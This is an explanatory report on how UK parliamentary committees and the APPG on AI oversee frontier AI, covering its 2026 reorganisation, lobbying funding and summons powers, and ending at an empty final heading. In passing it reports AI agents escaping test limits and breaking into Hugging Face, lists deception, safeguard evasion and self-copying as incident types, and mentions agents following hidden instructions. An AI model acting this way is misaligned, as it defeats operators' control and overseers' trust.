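# Cross-party oversight of frontier AI in the UK Parliament

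## Who in Parliament oversees frontier AI?

Cross-party oversight of frontier AI means MPs and peers of different parties examining the most capable AI systems, the companies that build them, and what the UK government does about both. No single body in Parliament is responsible for this. Select committees do most of the formal questioning, while informal groups and individual members also take part but have weaker powers. In 2026 a new Prime Minister broke up the department that had dealt with AI, and later that year the House of Commons reorganised its committees to match, which changed who oversees frontier AI.

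### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. The same model may answer a student's questions, write software unattended for hours and help a chemist plan an experiment. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety from November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI by this generality from conventional tools with one task. The companies that train these models, called developers here, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

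The two kinds of risk that matter most for what follows are misuse and loss of control. On misuse, *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), describes how AI makes cyber-attacks quicker and easier to mount at scale, and how it could help someone engineer a virus as a weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial written answer to a parliamentary question (Narayan, 2025), said that many experts take this possibility seriously and that it "warrants close attention".

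Kanishka Narayan, who gave that answer as a junior minister, is now Minister for Artificial Intelligence and has taken a sharper tone. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to the Commons on 7 September, Narayan (2026) reported that over the summer AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators never intended, in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI). He also cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber task a frontier model can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Rough points out that researchers still dispute what the risks are, how likely they are and what would reduce them.

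### How Parliament reaches ministers and companies

Parliament scrutinises ministers directly. They sit in one House or the other, they answer questions there, and each main department has a Commons committee that follows its spending and policy. A private company owes Parliament no such regular account. MPs who want to know what a developer is doing can ask a minister what the government knows, call the company's staff as witnesses, or change the law so that the company has to tell someone. The first depends on what the minister has found out and the last can take years. There is a further difficulty with AI in particular: firms based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, which puts them, in the BIST Committee's view, beyond UK jurisdiction. (The abbreviation is for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.)

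**Questions and debates.** Any MP or peer who is not a minister can put a written question to the government and get a written reply. In October 2025 a member of the Lords asked whether ministers planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions. Two weeks later Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government without saying yes or no. She described AISI's research and added that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". Under this standing policy of point-of-use regulation, a medical regulator deals with AI in medicine and a financial regulator with AI in banking, but nobody regulates the development of the underlying model. The peer could not force a clearer answer, but written questions do produce dated statements of policy that other members can quote later.

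Members can press their case in debates, where a minister responds but need not do anything afterwards. In a December 2025 debate on AI safety, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a speaker who had once worked for the communications regulator Ofcom said that Britain had held back from regulating the internet in order to support innovation, and that a few large companies had ended up owning most of it. The speaker wanted wider rules and better enforcement for automated tools. Members can also ask for an urgent question, which brings a minister to the chamber at short notice. Peers used one in July 2026 to press the new administration on funding and strategy for AI and science, Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

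An **all-party parliamentary group (APPG)** is an informal, registered cross-party group of MPs and peers with a shared interest. It can invite anyone to its meetings but cannot compel them to attend, and the government has no duty to reply to what it publishes. Outside organisations often handle the administration. In 2025, the APPG on AI had the Labour MP Allison Gardner as a co-chair and the Big Innovation Centre, a think tank, as its secretariat, according to the think tank's own record of a meeting, *AI Cybersecurity and Data Privacy* (2025).

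**Select and joint committees.** A select committee is a formal cross-party committee of one House that takes evidence and publishes reports. The BIST Committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, has a typical make-up, with seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. The Commons' own rules, called standing orders, let it send for witnesses and documents.

Ministers are the easiest witnesses to get. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records a July 2026 sitting at which Byrne and six colleagues asked three ministers, including Narayan, 43 numbered questions. The Lords also has committees, including a Science and Technology Committee separate from the Commons one. Its chair, Baroness Brown of Cambridge, welcomed the then technology secretary as a witness in the committee's *Secretary of State for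 Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). Joint committees draw members from both Houses and work in much the same way.

Much committee scrutiny happens by letter, which takes less effort than a hearing and is nearly as public. In September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology (SIT) Committee, sent Narayan a letter that the House of Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Onwurah asked what reporting requirements cover such events and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. She gave him two weeks to reply and said she would publish his response. Ministers can still answer such letters without disclosing much. When Byrne wrote to him about AI regulation that month, Narayan (2026) replied within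 a week. He said he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*, and said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

A full inquiry ends in a report with recommendations, and the government is expected to respond. The cover page of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) gives the usual deadline as two months. On that timetable, ministers should respond to *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, by mid-January 2027. They may reject every recommendation. A committee's leverage is publicity and the prospect of questioning the same minister again.

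**The Liaison Committee.** The chairs of all Commons select committees sit on this committee. It questions the Prime Minister, whom no departmental committee covers, and oversees the committee system. According to its *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures* (2026), a sub-committee under Byrne is reviewing the list of "core tasks" that chairs first agreed for select committees in 2002. The review is about committees in general, though a list drawn up around government departments does not easily fit a technology that private companies develop, mostly abroad.

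**Legislation.** Only an Act of Parliament, or regulations made under one, can create new legal duties for a developer. Both Houses debate and amend bills, but the government controls most of the Commons timetable, and a bill without its support rarely becomes law. Backbenchers can introduce private member's bills. An order of 8 June gave these bills priority in the Commons on 13 Fridays in the 2026–27 session (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2026). Six of those Fridays had passed by 4 December, and AI bills compete with bills on every other subject for the same days.

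The government has passed no law specifically on frontier AI, although Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the companies with the most powerful models. Rough points out that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 does let ministers make regulations on AI safety, mainly to tackle illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used this power by mid-October.

### The AI Security Institute

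AISI is the government's main source of first-hand knowledge about frontier models, which makes it important to Parliament too. It began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as a result of commitments that governments and companies made at that year's Bletchley Park summit. It mainly tests new models before and after their release. Kyle (2025), then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, renamed it in February 2025. He told the Commons that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and leave bias and freedom of speech to others. AISI does research and gives advice but does not regulate. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers'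 goodwill. Parliament's knowledge of unreleased models therefore depends on a voluntary arrangement between the companies and a part of government.

### The reorganisation of 2026

Until the summer of 2026 the lines of accountability were fairly clear. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had set up in 2023, and the SIT Committee scrutinised that department. *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee*, a guide from Beyond the Vote, gives the committee's remit at the time as DSIT and its associated public bodies, and a wider brief to ensure that policy across government rested on sound scientific evidence. Kyle announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he wrote to Onwurah to explain the change and promised to keep both Houses informed of AISI's work (Kyle, 2025).

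Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, with Labour still in office, and abolished DSIT almost at once. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that the department had lasted just over three years. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, explains where its work went:

- Science and innovation joined the old Department for Business and Trade, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).
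- Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.
- AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government that supports the Prime Minister.

A new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI, now leads overall strategy. *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Louise Haigh at the Cabinet Office and Jonathan Reynolds at BIST among the new ministers. Narayan is AI minister in both departments and attends Cabinet.

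This is arguably a promotion for AISI, which now sits much closer to the Prime Minister, but the effect on Parliament was less clear. Markson's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reported that two weeks after the announcement, Onwurah was still asking ministers to confirm which teams were going where. The record of the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) shows that three senior ministers sent a joint letter on 8 September, a week before the committee held a hearing on the changes. Burnham had meanwhile cut the number of Cabinet committees, the groups of ministers that take collective decisions, from 12 to seven. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) noted that none of the seven has a specific brief for science or technology.

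### Which committee now shadows AISI?

When departments change, the Commons usually converts an existing committee instead of creating a new one. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, says this is appealing because the chair and members can stay on without a new election. The Commons did this in 2023, when it turned its business and energy committee into the Business and Trade Committee.

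It followed the same course in September 2026. Research Agenda set out the plan on the eve of the vote. Byrne's Business and Trade Committee would become the BIST Committee and lead on the enlarged department. Onwurah's committee would drop "Innovation" from its title and become the Science and Technology Committee. Its official remit would cover only the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, as it had before 2023. Parliament's later pages confirm the change. By 15 October, Onwurah was speaking as chair of the renamed committee in its *What should MPs put under the microscope* (2026), which reported that AI was among the public's clearest concerns in the committee's call for ideas.

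The SIT Committee continues under a shorter name with the same chair, but it has lost the department that gave it a formal claim on AISI. That claim did not clearly pass to any other committee. The remit printed in *Guardrails for growth* covers BIST "and its associated public bodies", but AISI is part of the Cabinet Office. Before the reorganisation, the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee dealt with the Cabinet Office, mostly on the civil service and the constitution, which have little to do with testing AI models. On paper, neither of the two committees with an obvious interest in AISI has it in its remit.

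In practice, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) Committee has taken on the work. On 13 October it questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then the developers, then AISI and senior officials. The next day, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it announced a standing inquiry that will stay open as individual pieces of work finish, so that the committee can return to unanswered questions. Narayan also holds a post in BIST, which gives the committee a legitimate reason to call him to give evidence.

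Whether an informal claim is good enough depends on how willingly AISI and the Cabinet Office cooperate, and the early signs were mixed. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director on 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that a July request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. He also complained that AISI had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. The delay may be partly due to the upheaval in Whitehall, and in July AISI was still in the remit of Onwurah's committee, not Byrne's. AISI did appear five weeks after the letter.

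A committee with a narrow remit can still look beyond it. The renamed Science and Technology Committee lists an education minister and health officials among its witnesses, and it scheduled a session on *Scientific research funding* (2026) for November, though none of these belongs to the Government Office for Science. Onwurah could presumably keep asking about AI, but she has lost the standing of the lead committee, which ministers expect to hear from and officials brief first.

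| Body | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| All-party parliamentary groups | MPs and peers of any party | None; can invite speakers and publish reports |
| BIST Committee | 11 MPs from three parties; chair Liam Byrne | Can send for witnesses and documents; government expected to reply to reports |
| Science and Technology Committee (Commons), formerly the SIT Committee | Cross-party MPs; chair Dame Chi Onwurah | Same powers, but a formal remit limited to the Government Office for Science |
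| Science and Technology Committee (Lords) | Peers | Takes evidence from ministers and others; government expected to reply to reports |
| Liaison Committee | Chairs of all Commons select committees | Questions the Prime Minister |
| The two Houses together | All MPs and peers | Can pass laws that bind developers within UK jurisdiction |

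## What does the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI do?

The APPG on AI is the informal group at Westminster that deals most directly with the subject. MPs and peers launched it in January 2017. Outside speakers brief members at its meetings, and the group publishes a record of what they said. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* (2024) gives its purpose as addressing the "economic, social and ethical implications" of developing and using AI. Parallel Parliament's directory from early 2026, *All Party Parliamentary Groups*, adds the aim of unleashing "the full potential of AI in all sectors" while ensuring responsible use, which makes the group's stated purpose wider than oversight and partly promotional.

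Allison Gardner co-chairs the group with Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. The vice-chairs are Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, and Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative peer. The group's programme for 2026 and 2027 lists another 30 MPs and 13 peers as members. One of them is Liam Byrne, who chairs the BIST Committee, so he at least has access to what the group hears.

The group's secretariat, Big Innovation Centre, organises the meetings, publishes the reports and handles relations with sponsors. An advisory board of 20 people from companies, law firms, universities and research bodies meets four times a year to discuss the group's direction. Meta is the only frontier developer on the board. Two other members come from organisations that work on the risks of advanced AI: the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit.

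### One session from start to finish

The meeting of 26 January 2026 is the easiest to follow because two accounts of it exist. APPG AI published its own report, *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026), and CMS, a law firm with a seat on the advisory board, published *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The group sets its themes well in advance (the current programme runs to November 2027) and lists questions for each. The January theme was "horizon scanning", or looking at where the technology is heading, and its questions ranged from synthetic data to quantum computing. A few were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. These covered how to "evaluate, align, and safely deploy" such systems and what oversight of frontier models would require.

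Five speakers then gave evidence over two hours in a House of Lords committee room. The best known was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who joined online. He had left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist about a month earlier and was now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up.

LeCun told members not to picture future AI as a stronger version of today's. He said large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are good with text but badly suited to the physical world. He expected that within a few years a new kind of system would understand the real world as broadly as language models handle language, and said that building it was more or less his company's purpose.

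He was more worried about who would control AI. He argued that people will soon get most of their information through AI assistants, and that it would be dangerous to leave those to "a handful of companies on the west coast of the US" or to China. His remedy was open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Governments elsewhere could support them jointly, with each country keeping its data at home while helping to train a shared model.

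When members asked about regulation, LeCun said governments should regulate applications that affect people's lives and leave research and development alone. He said rules on research would stop scientists from exchanging work, kill open-source projects, and give more power to the largest companies, which could afford to comply. He dismissed concerns about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. CMS noted his view that worrying about it now was like worrying about turbo jets in 1915. Jet aircraft first flew in 1939, so the comparison would put the problem a couple of decades away.

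LeCun is a respected scientist, but he was giving one side of a dispute among experts, and his new company depends on language models being a dead end. Nobody on the panel was there to argue the other side. Viv Kendon spoke about quantum computing, Mihaela van der Schaar about AI in the health service, and Mark Taylor, a lawyer, about synthetic data. Six months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI system evidently does not need to be superintelligent to escape its operators' control, and the jet comparison did not help members understand that risk. LeCun also told them that future systems would not be agents of the present kind, because those are too difficult to control, and that remark has held up better.

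The fifth speaker, Bob De Caux of the software company IFS, made the remarks most relevant to the events of that summer. He described agents as software, usually built around a language model, that takes a goal, breaks it into steps and acts on them. He thought the main new security risk was that an agent might read untrusted material containing hidden instructions and carry them out. He recommended that every high-impact agent have a named operator, an auditable record of its actions, and incident reporting. He placed responsibility on the organisation that deploys an agent, but this leaves open what the developer of the underlying model is responsible for.

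Members' questions were blunter than the presentations. One MP asked how parliamentarians could avoid being "hoodwinked" and protect the human race, and whether agents might invent ways of communicating that people cannot follow. Kendon replied that the problem was not new and that technical standards might deal with it. Van der Schaar thought agents might be safer because they come from different companies. A peer said the Lords had debated superintelligence twice in three weeks.

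Members also asked whether the UK needed an AI bill. LeCun supported a bill that would speed up progress, for instance on infrastructure, but opposed one that would regulate the technology itself. De Caux preferred separate rules for each sector. Kendon thought it was too early for a bill, and van der Schaar wanted regulators to understand the technology first and not copy the United States or the European Union.

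Birgitte Andersen, chief executive of Big Innovation Centre, was rapporteur for the 50-page report, published in February. It contains edited transcripts, findings and five priorities for the UK. It omits the exchange about being hoodwinked, the jet comparison and the answers on an AI bill, and a warning near the front says it covers only "crucial discussion elements". According to the findings, most speakers saw AGI and superintelligence as longer-term concerns. The findings advise against letting "speculative future risks" distract from present needs. They also record broad agreement that regulation should focus on how people use AI and not on the technology, which is close to the government's existing point-of-use policy. De Caux's call for incident reporting appears in his transcript but not among the five priorities.

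Ministers do not have to reply to the group's report. A member may quote it in a debate or base a written question on it, and any effect on policy depends on someone doing so.

### How often does frontier risk come up?

The group's 2026 programme came closest to frontier risk in January. The table lists every event in the programme, including the two the group arranged with other bodies. The later entries give the planned dates and themes.

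| Date in 2026 | Theme | Frontier risk on the agenda? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Horizon scanning | In part: questions on AGI safety and oversight of frontier models |
| 9 March | AI Growth Zones (areas for AI infrastructure) | No, beyond a general question on safety and testing |
| 28 April | AI and fusion energy, with the Fusion Energy APPG | No |
| 18 May | Technology sovereignty | No; dependence on American companies |
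| 15 June | Young people's views on AI | No |
| 18 June | Consumer interests, with four regulators | No |
| 7 September | UK leadership and geopolitics | Marginally: international frameworks and defence AI |
| 19 October | Autonomous vehicles | No |
| 16 November | AI in welfare and policing | No |

None of the nine events has loss of control, dangerous capabilities or the conduct of developers as its main theme. The May session on sovereignty discussed developers as suppliers on whom the UK depends, but did not cover how safely they build their models. The group had planned to discuss Britain's global leadership in AI on 7 September, the same day Narayan told the Commons about the summer's incidents.

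Sessions in 2025 had a similar focus. APPG AI's *AI & Government* (2025) records a January meeting on AI in public services and welfare. APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2026) covers a June event marking 40 years of the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator. Another 2025 meeting was on cybersecurity and data privacy. Cybersecurity overlaps with dangerous capabilities, but its pairing with privacy suggests the session was more about protecting organisations than testing frontier models.

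The programme for 2027 has seven more sessions, on subjects such as robotics, education and the environment. A session in May covers human autonomy, mostly consent and AI nudging people's choices. One in September covers national security, including autonomous weapons. "AI Safety, Standards & Ethical Governance" is on the group's list of key topics, but neither year's calendar has a session devoted to it.

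Counting themes is a crude measure because members can raise any topic, as the MP did in January. The group also never set out to specialise in frontier AI, and welfare algorithms or driverless cars affect constituents sooner. Still, a member who relied only on the group would have learned little in 2026 about how developers test their models or what happens when the tests go wrong.

### The rules for all-party groups

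The Commons tightened the rules for all such groups after an inquiry by its Committee on Standards, the cross-party committee that deals with MPs' conduct. The committee's *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* set out the final proposals, with the new rules in an annex. The Commons considered a government motion to approve them on 19 July 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2023).

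According to PoliticsHome's *Charities Suffer From APPG Rule Changes*, stricter rules for all-party parliamentary groups took effect on 31 March 2024. Each group must have exactly four officers, two of them from the Commons, and at least 20 members. An MP can be an officer of no more than six groups. Foreign governments may not provide or pay for a secretariat. The article also reported charities' complaints that setting up a group had become "very difficult".

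All-party parliamentary groups must publish a list of their members, including any from outside Parliament, or supply it on request if they have no website. Nick Smith, who answers MPs' questions for the House of Commons Commission, set out this rule in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2024), adding that the Committee on Standards, rather than the Commission, is responsible for the official guide to the rules. In another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2026), he quoted the guide as saying that a secretariat must not hold a group's funds and that only the group's officers may have access to them. Under the House of Commons' *The Code of Conduct together with the Guide to the Rules*, the MP who chairs a group is answerable if the group or its secretariat breaks the rules.

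Parallel Parliament's page on the APPG on AI lists 15 officers who all left on 13 December 2023, presumably to bring the number of officers down to four. But several, including Baroness Kramer and Viscount Stansgate, are now ordinary members, and the group has since given two other peers the title of honorary vice-chair.

A group must also register the outside support it gets. The register lists money to the pound and the value of benefits in kind, such as a free secretariat, in bands of £1,500.

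### Who pays for the group?

The APPG on AI declares its secretariat as a benefit in kind from Big Innovation Centre. For the year to 20 October 2025 it put the value at £90,001 to £91,500, according to mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2026), from a charity that tracks the register. The entry named 19 organisations that paid Big Innovation Centre to do the work:

- Consultancies and IT services firms: Capgemini, Cognizant, Deloitte and Ernst & Young (EY).
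- Larger companies: BT Group, Duolingo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Santander.
- Law firms: CMS and Osborne Clarke.
- Universities, research and public bodies: Brunel University London, Queen Mary University of London, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British Standards Institution and Innovate UK.
- Other companies: AMI Limited, Favom, Uptitude and WindWorkX.

The register doesn't give separate amounts, but an equal split would come to less than £5,000 for each of the 19 payers. None of them is a frontier developer, although Microsoft and Oracle paid in 2020. AMI Limited is not LeCun's AMI Labs, since APPG AI (2023) listed it as a sponsor more than two years before he left Meta.

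The sum is not unusual for such groups. In early 2026, the group on anti-corruption and responsible tax had about £184,500 in declared benefits, and the armed forces group had nearly £230,000.

The group's previous entry expired in October 2025, and for a time the register showed no benefits for the group. On 30 March 2026 it registered a new benefit, which mySociety gives as £49,501 to £51,000 for a secretariat from 26 January to 20 October. The annual rate is about £68,000, roughly a quarter below the previous year's. The new entry names Big Innovation Centre but no funders behind it. The think tank may now be covering the cost itself, or the entry may be incomplete. mySociety's comparisons in May and June list no correction.

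Earlier register entries also gave an incomplete picture of who supported the group. Its 2023–24 brochure thanked 13 sponsors, but seven of them, including BT and Cognizant, were missing from the entries for 2023 and 2024. Those seven may have joined late or paid for something other than the secretariat.

### Does the money buy access?

The Committee on Standards called APPGs a valuable part of Parliament's work but found "a significant risk of improper access and influence by commercial entities" (*Committee announces new proposals to tighten rules and improve transparency*, 2023). The worry is that a company that pays for a group's staff gains a say in what the group discusses and access to the MPs who might regulate it.

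There is good evidence that organisations that pay for the APPG on AI's secretariat get access to the group. Thirteen of the 20 people on its advisory board work for organisations on the 2024–25 list of payers. The Information Commissioner and four others gave evidence at the group's June 2025 event on privacy. Three of the four came from Deloitte, Osborne Clarke and Santander, which were all paying for the secretariat at the time, and the fourth came from North Yorkshire Council. The five speakers in January 2026 included one from Osborne Clarke and one from IFS, which has a seat on the advisory board.

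Defenders of the system reply that Parliament gives APPGs no budget or staff, so someone else has to pay for the work. The Speakers' Working Group on All-Party Groups (2012), of which Lord Clement-Jones was a member, refused to see the groups as "an area of activity for which the Houses should apologise". Secretariat providers stress openness. Policy Connect, a think tank that runs several groups, commits itself to transparency in its *Code of Governance* and invites questions about its work. The APPG on AI can also point to its range of backers, which include universities and a public agency, and to its published sessions. A privacy lawyer is also an obvious person to invite to a meeting on privacy.

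None of this proves that sponsors wrote the group's conclusions, and frontier developers have less financial influence over it than the charge might suggest. Sponsorship is more likely to affect which subjects the group covers. Consultancies and law firms earn money by helping clients adopt AI, so a programme heavy on adoption and infrastructure suits them. It also suits many MPs, so the sponsors may not have asked for it. The transparency argument is sound only if the declarations are complete, so it matters that an entry for 2026 names no outside payer.

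The ban on foreign support applies to foreign governments, so an American company can pay for a group's secretariat. When an MP asked in May 2026 whether lobbyists who run secretariats can take money from overseas, Smith replied by quoting the rule about foreign governments (Parallel Parliament, *All-party Parliamentary Groups*, 2026). Google, the parent company of one AI developer, and ARK Data Centres pay a communications firm for the Data Centres APPG's secretariat, which is worth £39,001 to £40,500. The group's entry did not name the two companies until it was updated on 29 May 2026.

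### Is it Parliament's "only permanent, authoritative voice" on AI?

The group describes itself in these terms in its 2026–27 programme. Each part of the claim is doubtful.

An APPG must hold annual meetings and register again after a general election, and it can lapse. The Digital Regulation and Responsibility APPG, where Clement-Jones had been vice-chair, was on the register in December 2025 but had gone by April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation and Responsibility APPG*. The APPG on AI has lasted since 2017 because its members and sponsors have kept it going.

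The All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI has no formal authority and does not speak for either House. Its programme states that Parliament appointed Big Innovation Centre as secretariat, but each group chooses its own. Some of the programme's wording may be house style. Big Innovation Centre's *Driving digital transformation with APPGs* applies the phrase "permanent voices" to all its groups, including those on blockchain and digital finance.

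The APPG on AI is one of several parliamentary bodies that work on AI. Select committees of both Houses do so with formal powers, and several other APPGs cover parts of the field. One is interested in data centres as a source of growth and promises to scrutinise the industry's challenges (Parallel Parliament's *Data Centres APPG* (2026)). Another, chaired by Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, registered in April 2026 to promote debate on new technology (Parallel Parliament's *Data and Emerging Technologies APPG* (2026)). A third holds briefings on digital threats to consumers, business and national infrastructure (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Business Resilience APPG*). Frontier models are relevant to the work of all three, but none has the safety of these models, or the conduct of the companies that build them, as its stated purpose.

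## What happens when MPs question AI developers?

All-party groups depend on speakers who want to come. Select committees mostly do too, but they can also issue orders. Standing Order No. 152 lets a departmental committee send for "persons, papers and records", and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee names it as the main source of its powers. This power works fairly well on people in Britain who care about their reputation here, but hardly works on a chief executive or computer logs in California.

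### How a summons works

A committee nearly always invites a witness first. If the witness declines or keeps putting it off, members can vote to summon them. The chair signs a summons giving the time and place, and the Serjeant at Arms, the official in charge of security and order in the Commons, has it delivered. In July 2011 Rupert and James Murdoch turned down the date the Commons culture committee had offered them to answer questions about phone hacking at the *News of the World*. The committee summoned them, and both appeared within a week.

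Newspapers tend to say "summoned" whether a committee has invited a witness or ordered them to attend. *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) used the word in September for what the committee called an invitation. Declining an invitation breaks no rule, but someone who ignores an order may be in contempt of Parliament, which means obstructing either House in its work.

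The procedure for papers is similar. A committee could order a company in the UK to hand over test records or internal emails. However, a committee cannot order an MP or a peer to attend, so it could not have compelled Lord Booth-Smith, the witness Anthropic sent in October 2026. To get papers held by a government department, MPs generally need a vote of the whole House, which a government with a majority can usually defeat.

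Witnesses must not mislead a committee, but few testify under oath. Members can require an oath, and lying under one is perjury. Parliamentary privilege stops anyone from suing a witness in the British courts over what they tell a committee. This protects former employees of AI companies who have signed confidentiality agreements, although an American court might not give them the same protection.

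### What happens if a witness refuses

A committee cannot punish a witness who refuses to cooperate. It reports the refusal to the House of Commons, which normally asks its Committee of Privileges to investigate. The House then votes on whether the witness committed a contempt and what to do about it. The whole process can take months.

The only penalty the Commons can impose in practice is a formal reprimand. It last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in the nineteenth century. If it tried either today, it would be acting as both accuser and judge, and the person punished could argue that they had been denied a fair trial.

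Dominic Cummings, who ran the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum, tested this in 2018 by refusing to appear before the culture committee. In April 2019 the Commons found him in contempt and admonished him by passing a resolution, which did not require him to attend. Less than four months later he was the Prime Minister's chief adviser.

In 2022 the Committee of Privileges proposed making it a criminal offence to ignore a committee's summons without a reasonable excuse. A court would decide guilt, so the witness would get a fair trial and Parliament would have a penalty it could use. The main objection was that judges would have to consider whether a committee's demand was reasonable, although the Bill of Rights of 1689 bars courts from questioning Parliament's proceedings. The government of the day did not legislate.

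Most people MPs invite come anyway, because refusing is public and looks bad. AI developers also come because they want to sell to the British government and influence any law it writes, and refusing would help with neither.

### Why people and papers abroad are out of reach

The Commons cannot enforce an order outside the UK, as the culture committee found in 2018 when it tried to question Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta). That March, newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg declined the committee's invitation to explain, and Facebook sent its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer. Members thought Schroepfer had left too many questions unanswered and asked for Zuckerberg again. Damian Collins, the committee's chair, warned that the committee would issue a formal summons the next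 time Zuckerberg entered the country.

Zuckerberg answered questions from the US Congress and the European Parliament in spring 2018. He did not attend when members of nine parliaments met in Westminster that November to question Facebook, and the chair behind his name card was left empty. The company sent Richard Allan, a senior policy executive who also sat in the House of Lords.

The same committee did get some of Facebook's internal documents that month, but only because a man with access to them was visiting London on business. He was Ted Kramer, the founder of an American software company that was suing Facebook, and a Californian court had sealed the papers. Collins sent the Serjeant at Arms to Kramer's hotel with an order to hand them over. Kramer eventually complied, and the committee published about 250 pages.

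AI developers are in much the same position. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are headquartered in California. A committee could summon staff from their London offices and order those offices to produce papers they hold, but it could not make the parent company send over its logs. Google DeepMind is the exception because it is headquartered in London, and a committee could summon its leaders and many of its researchers.

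### How the October hearing came about

The hearing of 13 October 2026 grew out of an inquiry into AI and the future of work. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, had described its July request to meet AISI as "central" to finishing that inquiry. By September, Byrne was planning a session on trust and AI security for when Parliament returned. Narayan welcomed the plan and agreed that the subject deserved "serious scrutiny".

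The committee published its letters to the four companies on 22 September, three weeks before the hearing. They still described the session as part of its work on the UK's economic strategy for AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed questions that members might ask:

- **Testing:** Should companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or should the law require testing before release?
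- **Reporting:** Would they accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents? The examples were deception by a model, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised self-copying and signs that human control was failing.
- **Competition:** What stops rivalry between companies or countries from becoming a "race to the bottom" on safety, and which international requirements should be compulsory?

Publishing the questions gave the companies time to agree their positions internally, so no witness could fairly claim to need notice. But most of the questions are about what the law should be, and a policy director can answer those without knowing much about what happened inside the company that summer. A request for the number and dates of incidents since January would have been harder to answer with a general statement.

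The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) sets out the programme:

| Start | Witnesses | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2pm | Daniel Kokotajlo | Executive director, AI Futures Project |
| | Aengus Lynch | AI researcher |
| | Steven Adler | Co-founder and chief scientist, Guidelight AI Standards |
| | Geoffrey Irving | Co-founder and chief scientist, Resolution |
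| 3pm | Lord Booth-Smith | Head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Anthropic |
| | Tom Duff Gordon | Vice-president and head of policy for the same region, OpenAI |
| | Owen Larter | Senior director, Google DeepMind |
| | Rob Sherman | Vice-president for global policy, Meta |
| 4pm | Henry de Zoete | Director, AISI |
| | Cat Little | Permanent secretary (the most senior official), Cabinet Office |
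| | Alexandra Jones | Director general for science, innovation and growth, BIST |

Four companies shared an hour, so each had about 15 minutes, including questions. If members had split that time evenly among the three subjects, each company would have had five minutes on whether the law should require it to test its models.

Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, is missing from the list of witnesses. Koopman (2026) reported in mid-September, in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, that the committee had invited him. His evidence would have been much more recent than that of the former OpenAI staff who did appear.

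### What the former employees said

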